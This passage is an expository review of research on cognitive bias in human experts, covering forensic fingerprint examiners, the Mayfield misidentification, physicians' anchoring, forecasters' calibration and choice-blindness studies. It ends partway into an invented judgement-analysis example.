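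The other person's conclusions influenced the specialists but didn't lead them into mistakes. Specialists who had seen the conclusions gave fewer definite answers than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. They seem to have become warier of declaring a match. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, the students tended to make mistakes by following the conclusions, especially wrong ones. Langenburg and colleagues counted 4 errors by specialists and 46 by students. Since there were twice as many students, a fairer comparison is about 8 against 46, still a large gap.

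This result is more encouraging about experts than Dror's, but caution can also do harm. An examiner who won't commit to a conclusion may fail to report a match that would have identified the culprit or a non-match that would have cleared a suspect, and a count of wrong answers doesn't include these failures.

Later studies of fingerprint examiners are inconclusive. Valente Gonçalves (2021), in *Errare humanum est?*, compared 41 experts with 57 laypeople. The experts were more accurate, but the same kinds of information tended to make both groups slower and less accurate. In a second study, 67 examiners from nine countries took part in a simulated verification. Only particular kinds of information had an effect compared with control trials, which Valente Gonçalves sees as a challenge to guidelines that would withhold all such information from examiners.

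Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of information about a case before asking them to compare prints. Withholding all of the case information, or only the irrelevant parts, made no detectable difference to their judgements. The examiners may have ignored what they had read. But the prints may also have been too clear for case details to matter, or the details may have been too mild, since ordinary facts about a case are much weaker than being told that a print is a famous mismatch.

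### Counting the studies

Forensic scientists have run many more experiments like these. A systematic review, *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019), found 29 studies. Other writers often report that all 29 showed bias. For example, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) quotes the review for the claim that 29 studies in 14 disciplines "demonstrate influence of confirmation bias". The Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, employed both reviewers. In a summary it published (2019), Cooper calls the results "very consistent".

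However, the 29 studies are all those the reviewers found, whether or not they detected bias. The reviewers considered two too flawed to provide useful evidence, and only 22 had analysed practitioners or trainees, either separately or alongside students. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of 11, and knowing an earlier decision did so in 4 of 4. The way examiners received comparison samples, such as one suspect's print alone instead of several people's prints together, also influenced conclusions in 4 of 4.

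This is still substantial evidence that context can influence forensic experts. But a count of studies doesn't show how large the influence was or whether it did any harm. Langenburg's experiment would count as finding an influence, even though it reduced errors. Dror and Charlton's would presumably count as well, although its result rests on a difference of two decisions. Studies that find nothing may also be harder to publish, in which case 9 out of 11 is too high.

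### Ambiguous evidence

Misleading information seems to have the most effect when the evidence is unclear. Five of the six decisions that changed in Dror and Charlton's experiment concerned difficult pairs of fingerprints. In an earlier experiment, Dror and colleagues found that emotional details about a crime made students more likely to see a match, but only when the prints were ambiguous. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which context mattered more for distorted or incomplete bite marks and for inconclusive lie-detector charts.

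Even a perfectly logical person would show this pattern. Suppose an examiner starts out 50% confident that two prints match (the figures here are invented). If the ridges are clear, and 1,000 times as likely to be seen if the prints match as if they don't, her confidence should rise to 99.9%. Learning of an alibi that divides the odds of a match by ten should then lower it only to 99%. If the print is smudged, and the ridges are only three times as likely if the prints match, her confidence should rise to 75%, and the same alibi should then lower it to 23%.

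So an examiner who used everything she knew to work out who had left a print would change her mind mainly about smudged prints, and she could do so while seeing every ridge correctly. Dror's team had told her to consider only the ridges, so her mistake would be to present her answer as a finding about them. We can't tell from a changed decision whether the ridges looked different to her or whether she gave the story more weight than what she saw.

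Researchers studying faces have recently tried to separate what people see from what they decide. Stewart and Kukucka studied 149 American adults recruited online, not professional examiners. The participants compared a surveillance image of a robber with three faces that a facial-recognition program had supposedly returned as possible matches. The researchers had found the three men's pictures on the internet, and the men were presumably innocent, so any identification was a mistake. According to the profiles shown with the faces, one man had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the robbery happened, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the profiles to the faces at random.

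Of the 84 participants who identified somebody, 51% picked the man with the convictions, compared with about a third expected if the profiles had made no difference. Another 26% picked the man who had been in prison at the time, though he couldn't have committed the robbery. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that many people noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the date. Participants don't seem to have paid close attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a six-item check on what they had seen.

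In a second task, the faces came with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. Yet they were about equally likely to identify each of the three as the robber. The scores changed how similar people said the faces looked, and may also have changed how similar the faces looked to them.

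Curley and colleagues' 195 participants were also laypeople. Each watched short video clips of a person walking down a corridor and, after each clip, judged whether a photograph showed the same person. Before seeing some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had already judged the photograph a match or a non-match. These opinions were wrong half the time. When the photograph did show the right person, participants were correct 82% of the time without an opinion and 76% of the time after reading that it wasn't a match. When it showed someone else, a false report of a match reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%, a difference that could easily be chance.

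Curley and colleagues expected opinions to matter more when the video was blurry. The average scores moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers also conclude that skill with faces gives no protection against bias. Their evidence is weak, because only one participant scored highly enough to qualify as a super-recogniser, and scores on the skill test didn't predict overall accuracy in the experiment.

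We can therefore learn little about professionals from either study, but researchers have related findings on forensic workers. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the lists that a fingerprint database returns. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. In another study, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

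### How far expertise protects

Experts usually make fewer mistakes than novices in their own field, as the fingerprint experiments found, but this advantage may not extend to tasks that seem similar. In Pena's experiment, fingerprint examiners were better than students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing shoe prints. Experts can also be more accurate than novices and still be just as easily swayed by misleading expectations.

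Van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen (2019), in *The Forensic Confirmation Bias: A Comparison Between Experts and Novices*, tested the effect of expectations on 58 crime scene investigators and 36 students. They all examined an ambiguous mock crime scene and listed the traces they would secure. Some had been told it was a suicide, some a violent death, and some nothing. Those told it was a violent death listed the most traces. The investigators did no better than the students, who listed more of the crime-related traces but were also more confident in their first impressions.

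It is sensible to search more thoroughly after a report of murder, but a report of suicide can lead investigators to fail to collect the traces that would have proved it wrong. Digital evidence carries a similar risk. Berney-Edwards, in *Are Digital Forensics Experts prone to bias?*, describes a University of Oslo study in which examiners from eight countries analysed the same hard drive and found more or less evidence depending on what they had heard about the case.

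Ten years before the crime scene study, Langenburg directly compared how prone experts and novices are to bias and found that experts were less prone. Stewart and Kukucka nevertheless call the crime scene study the only one to have made this comparison. The two studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Fingerprint examiners have strict conventions about when to declare a match and can answer "inconclusive" when unsure, while investigators deciding which traces to collect have no equivalent.

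Mendel and colleagues also gave their Alzheimer's case to 75 medical students. Of the students, 25% searched mainly for support for their first diagnosis, compared with 13% of the psychiatrists. As among the psychiatrists, the students who searched this way did worst. Of these students, 63% reached the wrong diagnosis, compared with 27% of those who searched evenly and 26% of those who looked mainly for contrary evidence.

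The gap between 13% and 25% is small enough to be due to chance, but less experienced psychiatrists also searched for support more often than more experienced ones. Experience didn't clearly improve diagnosis, since 64% of the students and 59% of the psychiatrists eventually recognised Alzheimer's disease. The mistake affected the treatment psychiatrists recommended, as 93% of those who recognised the disease chose a drug for dementia and none of those who settled on depression did.

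In Mendel's study, unlike the fingerprint experiments, nearly everyone began with the same wrong impression, and the psychiatrists chose for themselves what to read. A psychiatrist who already doubted that the patient had depression might have looked for contrary evidence for that reason, and might have reached the right diagnosis however she searched. So although one-sided search and wrong diagnoses went together, the figures don't establish how many of the wrong diagnoses the search caused.

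How a task presents the alternatives may matter as much as experience. In *On the use of positive test strategies when diagnosing mental disorders*, Van der Heijden, Cefo and colleagues (2022) gave 86 Dutch psychiatrists, psychologists and trainees two written cases. For the first case, participants wrote their own questions, averaging 5.7 that would support their favoured diagnosis and 2.1 that would count against it. Supervisors with about 18 years' experience were as one-sided as junior colleagues with three.

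For the second case, the clinicians chose up to 15 questions from a list of 100. The supervisors' choices were now almost balanced, with 7.2 supporting questions and 6.6 opposing ones, compared with 9.1 and 4.9 for the juniors. Experienced clinicians may recognise a good opposing question when they see it but seldom think of one unprompted. The two cases described different patients, though, so something about the second patient could also explain the change. The study didn't examine whether a balanced set of questions led to better diagnoses.

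### Scientists judging unwelcome results

Experiments can also use scientists' existing beliefs instead of giving them a misleading story. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes one that Koehler published in 1993. He wrote descriptions of an imaginary telepathy test and posted them to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The versions differed in how careful the methods were, for instance in how they separated the "sender" from the receiver, and in whether they reported evidence for telepathy.

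About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Both groups gave higher ratings to studies whose results agreed with their beliefs. The effect seemed larger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. Their written comments didn't follow the same pattern. Most were critical whatever the study's quality, and parapsychologists criticised the careful studies as much as the poor ones. Ersby suggests that sceptics who gave a study a low score couldn't always find detailed reasons for doing so.

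A sceptic could defend some of this. If telepathy is very unlikely to exist, a result in its favour is a sign that something went wrong in the experiment, perhaps something the description didn't mention. That would be a good reason to doubt the result, but a worse reason to give the randomisation method low marks, since the method is the same whatever the result.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, had found something similar among journal reviewers. Mahoney sent 75 reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers agreed poorly with one another and were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. Mahoney points out that this affects which findings become public, so individual reviewers' bias can become a bias in the literature that other experts rely on.

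Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, 2023) surveyed biologists about how they read graphs. Strong prior beliefs influenced inexperienced researchers more than the most experienced ones. But a p-value could persuade researchers at every level of experience that an ambiguous graph showed a strong result. Hermer and colleagues suggest that experience may even strengthen the habit of using a p-value as a shortcut for judging effect size.

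### Expert witnesses and the side that hires them

In court, an expert's expectations often come from the side that hired them. It is hard to tell from trial records whether being hired by one side changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem. He recruited more than 100 practising forensic experts by offering free training, and built an elaborate deception around a simulated legal case.

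For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two widely used measures of risk. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defence.

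The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance between a score and the average). If the scores followed a bell curve, this gap would place the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim an allegiance effect only among "some" experts.

Unlike people who favour a hypothesis without any stake in it, these experts had an apparent client, and may have wanted to please that client or be hired again. If two groups give the same offender different scores, at least one group is wrong on average, but the scores don't show which is closer to the truth. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, most expert witnesses believe that they do their job objectively, so asking them about their allegiance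 wouldn't have revealed it.

### From the experiments to ordinary work

These experiments show that expectations can change experts' judgements, sometimes when the experts don't know they are being tested. They don't show how often this happens in normal work, because the researchers chose the evidence and the misleading information to give bias a chance to appear. Half of the pairs in Dror and Charlton's experiment were difficult, and every misleading statement pointed to the wrong answer. In an earlier review, *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019) conclude that flaws in method and a lack of realism limit how far such studies apply to real cases.

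How often bias changes decisions in practice depends heavily on some of the missing figures. If 20% of a laboratory's comparisons were difficult, misleading information accompanied 5% of those, and it changed a quarter of the decisions it accompanied, bias would alter one decision in 400. If all the comparisons that reach court were difficult and misleading information accompanied 20% of them, still changing a quarter of those decisions, bias would alter one in 20. The experiments provide a rough estimate of only one of these three quantities, the share of decisions that change when misleading information is present.

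There is a little evidence about how often examiners receive information they don't need. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that suspects' criminal records appear in more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination. But a criminal record isn't always misleading, because in many cases the suspect is guilty and it pushes the examiner towards a correct match.

That can make her more accurate, just as participants in Curley's face experiment were somewhat better at rejecting the wrong person when the super-recogniser's opinion was correct. Stewart and Kukucka argue that her judgement is still worthless as forensic evidence, because the court expects it to come from the examiner's skill and may count the criminal record twice. "Worthless" is too strong if she also studied the ridges, but the court would still give her opinion too much weight. An experiment that counts only wrong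 answers, or a laboratory that checks only whether its matches were correct, would miss this problem.

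## Expert judgement in practice: errors, confidence and accuracy

To study expert judgement in ordinary work, researchers have to reconstruct mistakes that came to light, compare many past decisions, or count how often confident experts were right. This is because nobody in that setting deliberately gives experts a misleading story to measure its effect.

### The wrong man's fingerprint

After the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, government investigators interviewed about 70 people. In the resulting 2006 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* traces the error in almost ridge-by-ridge detail.

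Spanish police had found the print on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. An FBI examiner marked seven "points" (places where a ridge ends or splits) and ran a computer search of millions of fingerprints, which returned 20 candidates. One was Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from his military service and a teenage arrest. The examiner concluded that the print was his, a second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

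The examiners had some reason to find the match convincing, because ten of the points they relied on resembled both Mayfield's finger and that of Ouhnane Daoud, the Algerian man who had actually left the print. Such a close resemblance between two people is extremely rare, but a large search is much more likely to find one. If only one finger in 100 million resembled the print so closely (an invented figure), a database of 400 million fingers would contain about four. An examiner who had served on a certification board for 14 years told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which had begun with a computer search.

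The FBI's method required examiners to analyse a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's, so that the suspect's clear print couldn't suggest details in the smudged one. The seven points the examiner entered into the computer partly record what he saw at that stage. After seeing Mayfield's prints, he changed five of the seven points. He reinterpreted three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and moved another ending by one ridge. The changes made the crime-scene print look more like Mayfield's, but a comparison with Daoud's finger later showed that the original reading had been right for four of the five.

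The examiner also found five new points, which raised the number of similarities from 10 to 15. None was among the original seven, and Daoud's finger has none of them. The examiner and the unit chief also relied on pores and other tiny details, none of which matched Daoud. The chief found one pair of dots "very persuasive", though it was missing from another print Mayfield gave the same day. The examiners treated tiny details that agreed with Mayfield's prints as evidence and apparently dismissed those that disagreed as distortion. The whole upper left of the print didn't fit Mayfield's finger, and they decided that a separate touch, perhaps by another person, had produced it, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap.

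The Office of the Inspector General says the examiners reasoned circularly when they changed and added details, because they used Mayfield's prints to interpret the evidence against him. This is confirmation bias, but outside information did not cause it. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka recount that background information had made the examiners suspicious of Mayfield, but that account doesn't fit the original identification. The examiners' records gave his name and arrest record, and the investigators found no evidence that the laboratory knew he was a Muslim or had represented a convicted terrorist until after the second examiner had verified the match. The ten real similarities between the prints seem to have created the expectation of a match, so hiding the details of the case from the examiner probably would not have prevented the mistake.

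Background information mattered more later. On 13 April, Spanish police reported that the print didn't match Mayfield's. Two days later, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. By then the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion and his client. One admitted that they might have reconsidered more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Office of the Inspector General thinks this information probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but gives more weight to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its examiners. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. He spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI later formally apologised to him and his family.

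### Why the verifiers agreed

Both colleagues who checked the first examiner's work knew his conclusion before they looked at the print. The unit chief said his high regard for the other two had biased his review. The official verifier declined to be interviewed, and FBI rules hadn't required him to write down his reasons.

An expert appointed by the court also agreed with the FBI, on the same day that Spanish police named Daoud. Because this outsider had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague, the Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure for the official verifier's mistake. But the outsider knew what the FBI had concluded, and he later described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error makes pressure from colleagues a less likely explanation, but it is compatible with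 examiners being influenced by a conclusion they already know.

FBI examiners told the investigators that verifiers very rarely refused to confirm a match. The unit chief had not had to settle any disputes since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that the first examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that the checks were too weak to catch mistakes, but the agreement alone doesn't show which.

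Some members of an international panel also blamed the pressure of working on a terrorist attack. The investigators were better able to assess this suspected cause, because the same examiner had run computer searches for at least seven other prints from the investigation, under the same pressure, without declaring a match. Pressure didn't make him match every print, but it might still have affected how he treated an unusually close candidate.

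No such comparison exists for circular reasoning, because the report examined it in only one match, which was wrong. Examiners may also revise their points when they make correct matches, and we would need to know how often they do so to judge how dangerous the habit is. If a suspect did leave the smudged print, his clear print is a good guide to it, and revisions will often make the reading more accurate. We also don't know whether the examiner would have declared a match without the extra points, since eight similarities strongly influenced the court's expert.

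### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. The visits were to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung.

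Before a physician saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, and in the others might write only "shortness of breath". Ly and colleagues compared the two groups among visits to the same physician, adjusting for age, medical history, heart rate and other factors.

| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
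| Physician tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Physician ordered a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested for clots about a third less often when the note mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues see this as evidence of anchoring bias, the tendency to focus on one piece of information, often the first, and adjust too little for later information.

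The physicians might instead have been using relevant information. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been ill with it for longer, had more hospital admissions for it and had fewer recorded risk factors for clots. If they were less likely to have a clot, their physicians would have been right to test them less.

The last row of the table counts against this explanation, because about the same share of both groups turned out to have clots. The estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly have been up to about a fifth lower in the group whose notes mentioned heart failure, but even that is smaller than the one-third gap in testing. Every patient in the study also had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the note added little to what physicians could already have known and mainly made the diagnosis more prominent.

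This is good evidence that physicians gave heart failure too much weight, but the note may not have been the cause. Ly and colleagues point out that a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" may say the same to the physician. The records also omit some things physicians notice, such as swollen legs, and things a nurse might know about a regular patient. If those had made a clot much less likely, the difference should have appeared in the 30-day figures. But some of the clots found within 30 days may have formed after the visit, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were when the physicians had to decide.

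An experiment could avoid much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning different notes to similar patients, just as experiments with planted expectations randomly assign case information. The hospital records have the advantage of describing real decisions that physicians made under time pressure while treating sick patients.

The records also allow a rough estimate of the size of the problem. The note mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits. If physicians had diagnosed clots in the emergency department at the same rate as in other visits, they would have found about ten in this group, but the adjusted figures imply that they found three or four. Across the whole study, more than 900 patients received a clot diagnosis only after leaving the emergency department. The note, or something associated with it, would therefore account for less than 1% of those later diagnoses, partly because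 so few notes mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues agree that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

### How to measure calibration

The FBI examiner approved a court document that called his match a "100% identification". One error proves that a 100% claim was wrong, but it can't show whether an expert who says "90%" is too confident. That takes many judgements, grouped by stated confidence, as for this invented expert:

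| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 68 | 12 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |

This expert is well calibrated when she is unsure and overconfident when she is fairly sure. A listener who hears "90%" should think "70%".

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, puts a cost on the difference. It takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the judgement was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages over all the judgements. Lower scores are better. The 100 judgements she made at 90% confidence score:

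(70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.25

If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored:

(70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21

The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy. Someone who knew nothing and said "50%" every time would also score 0.25, so by this measure her overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of being right 70% of the time.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful expert also has to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

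Researchers can also ask for a range instead of a probability. If people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true answer, about 90% of those ranges should contain it. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that the share can be as low as 50%. They call this overprecision, a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how far the truth may lie from their favoured answer.

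### Physicians and hard cases

Confidence is most useful if it falls when a case is difficult. Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does by giving 118 American general internists two easier written cases and two harder ones. The physicians received each case in stages, starting with the patient's history, and gave their diagnoses and confidence at each stage.

The physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and only 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A rating of 6.4 needn't mean a 64% chance of being right, but physicians who could tell when they were likely to be wrong should have lowered their ratings much further on the harder cases.

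More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could keep them from discovering a mistake. The 6% isn't an error rate for ordinary practice, because the researchers used only four cases and deliberately included difficult ones. But the walk-in clinic physicians in Nickerson's review were overconfident about pneumonia in real patients, so the written format is unlikely to explain all of the overconfidence.

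### Political and economic forecasters

Calibration is easier to study in forecasts, because they can later be checked against events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts about politics, economics and other subjects for almost 20 years. AdvisorAnalyst's *Bold, Confident & WRONG* puts the total at about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events the experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, while more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen. Experts who explained the world through one big idea did worse and were more overconfident than those who drew on several.

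Economic forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions from American economic forecasters since 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that they were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were correct about two-thirds of the time. Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so optimism about the economy alone doesn't explain the overconfidence.

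Their overconfidence seems to depend on how far ahead they look. The survey asks them to divide 100% among ranges, such as the chance that inflation will be between 2.5% and 2.9%. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Federal Reserve compares the uncertainty implied by these answers with the forecasters' later errors. One to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the answers implied, so the typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times as large. Less than a year ahead, the forecasters were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

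The long-range result is statistically clear only for forecasts of economic growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out good calibration, partly because forecasters tend to be wrong at the same time. An unexpected recession can spoil hundreds of forecasts at once, so the 16,559 forecasts provide far fewer than 16,559 independent tests.

### Regular environments and prompt feedback

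Weather forecasters are much better calibrated than most political and economic forecasters. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers a way to explain the difference. Kahneman was best known for studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who made good decisions quickly. They wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed.

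Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for its signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those signs through long practice and prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

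Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since similar patterns of pressure and cloud recur and forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. A political expert predicting the fate of a government in ten years' time meets neither. Economic forecasters get regular feedback, but they find the distant future much harder to predict than the next few months. This fits Del Negro's finding that the same group could be overconfident about one and not the other.

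Fingerprint examiners work with regular material, since the ridges on a finger hardly change during a person's life, but they often lack feedback. The FBI examiners learned of their mistake because Spanish police identified another man, but few cases have a second laboratory working on the same print. An emergency physician may never hear that another hospital found a clot three weeks later. Long experience in such jobs can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

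However, the two conditions explain accuracy better than they explain calibration. Someone working in an unpredictable field will often be wrong, but can still be well calibrated by rarely claiming to be sure. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that this is possible in politics. Thousands of people forecast hundreds of events over three years, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points.

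The competition involved different people and questions from Tetlock's earlier study, so its better results can't be credited to any one cause. One plausible reason is that the participants answered questions with definite deadlines and knew the organisers would score their answers. If so, experts may be able to learn how much confidence is justified, even about events that nobody can predict well.

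### Bias in other people's work

Experts who rarely learn about their mistakes have little chance to notice their own bias. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*. They found that 71% saw cognitive bias as a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole and 52% in their own specialty, but only 26% in their own judgements.

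Any one of these examiners could be right that she is less biased than her colleagues, but if bias is common in a specialty, most of its examiners can't be exceptions. The survey collected opinions and didn't test casework, so it can't show which examiners were mistaken about themselves or how biased they were.

Many of the examiners also thought they could overcome bias by trying to ignore their expectations, and fewer than half had received any training on bias. Trying is unlikely to be enough, because a biased interpretation can feel like a careful one. The FBI examiner in the Mayfield case told investigators that when he compared two prints, he routinely ignored his original markings and considered the crime-scene print from a new perspective. He may have seen this as keeping an open mind, but he was also disregarding the one record that could have shown him that Mayfield's prints were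 changing what he saw.

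## Whether experts' stated reasons match what moved their judgement

A fingerprint examiner who admits that a suspect's confession helped persuade her of a match has made a biased judgement but explained it faithfully. A psychiatrist might instead weigh the evidence evenly but later name the wrong symptom as the one that settled the diagnosis. The studies of experts described so far mostly looked for bias in the judgements. To test the explanations, researchers also have to find out what moved a judgement and compare it with the reasons the person gives.

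### Stockings, faces and jam

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to judge which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

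In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the pairs raised the average share who gave the intended answer (in this case "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They offered explanations such as "My mother uses Tide".

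That explanation may be incomplete rather than false, since a student who had never seen the brand at home might not have thought of it, whether or not they had seen the word "ocean". Nisbett and Wilson accept that other causes may often have mattered more than the ones they introduced, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

Their explanation for these results is that people often look for a plausible cause of their judgement instead of consulting any memory of how they reached it. People mention the weave of a stocking because it is a plausible reason for liking it, whereas its place on a table isn't. On this account, stated reasons will often be right, because the real causes of a judgement are often plausible.

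Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people who hadn't seen the application guessed how much such details would influence them.

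For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, participants' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the participants' correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what affects such judgements.

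The three low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares only five details, so it could easily come out near zero even if the true correlation were high. Each participant also read only one version of the application, so the "true effects" are differences between group averages. The study therefore couldn't check any individual's account of her own judgement. Critics have also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis found signs that participants knew something about their own reasoning.

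The choice-blindness experiments that Peters cites, in which photographs are secretly swapped, can show that an individual has made a mistake. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people each made 15 choices between faces, and the experimenter swapped the photographs after three of those choices. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when every later sign of suspicion is counted.

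Independent raters then compared the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some memory of the real choice could survive the swap.

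People are little better at noticing swaps when they choose by taste or smell. In Hall et al. (2010), *Magic at the Marketplace*, participants chose between jams and between teas, and detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit, participants missed at least half of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss such swaps even after researchers allow for inattention, lack of interest and social pressure.

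These experiments show that people can confidently give specific reasons for a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually false. Someone who receives the photograph she chose and praises the woman's smile may well be naming what attracted her. But her confidence and the detail she gives don't help us tell whether she is explaining a choice she actually made.

Most participants in this research were students, shoppers or other volunteers making low-stakes choices. Experts have learned which facts ought to matter in their field, and they often must justify their decisions to colleagues. Either could make their explanations more faithful than a shopper's, or just make them sound more professional.

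### How judgement analysis works

The main method for testing professionals is judgement analysis, also called policy capturing. Researchers give an expert many cases that differ in known ways, estimate how much each factor moved her judgements, and compare these estimates with the importance she says each factor had. The method grew out of the work of the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) credits him with pioneering the study of how individuals use information to make clinical judgements.

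Suppose a doctor rates, from 0 to 100, how inclined she would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to eight patients. The patients and ratings are invented, and cover every combination of three factors:

| High cholesterol | Smoker | Family history of heart disease | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 22 |
| No | No | Yes | 21 |
| No | Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 37 |
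| Yes | No | No | 67 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 66 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 75 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 82 |

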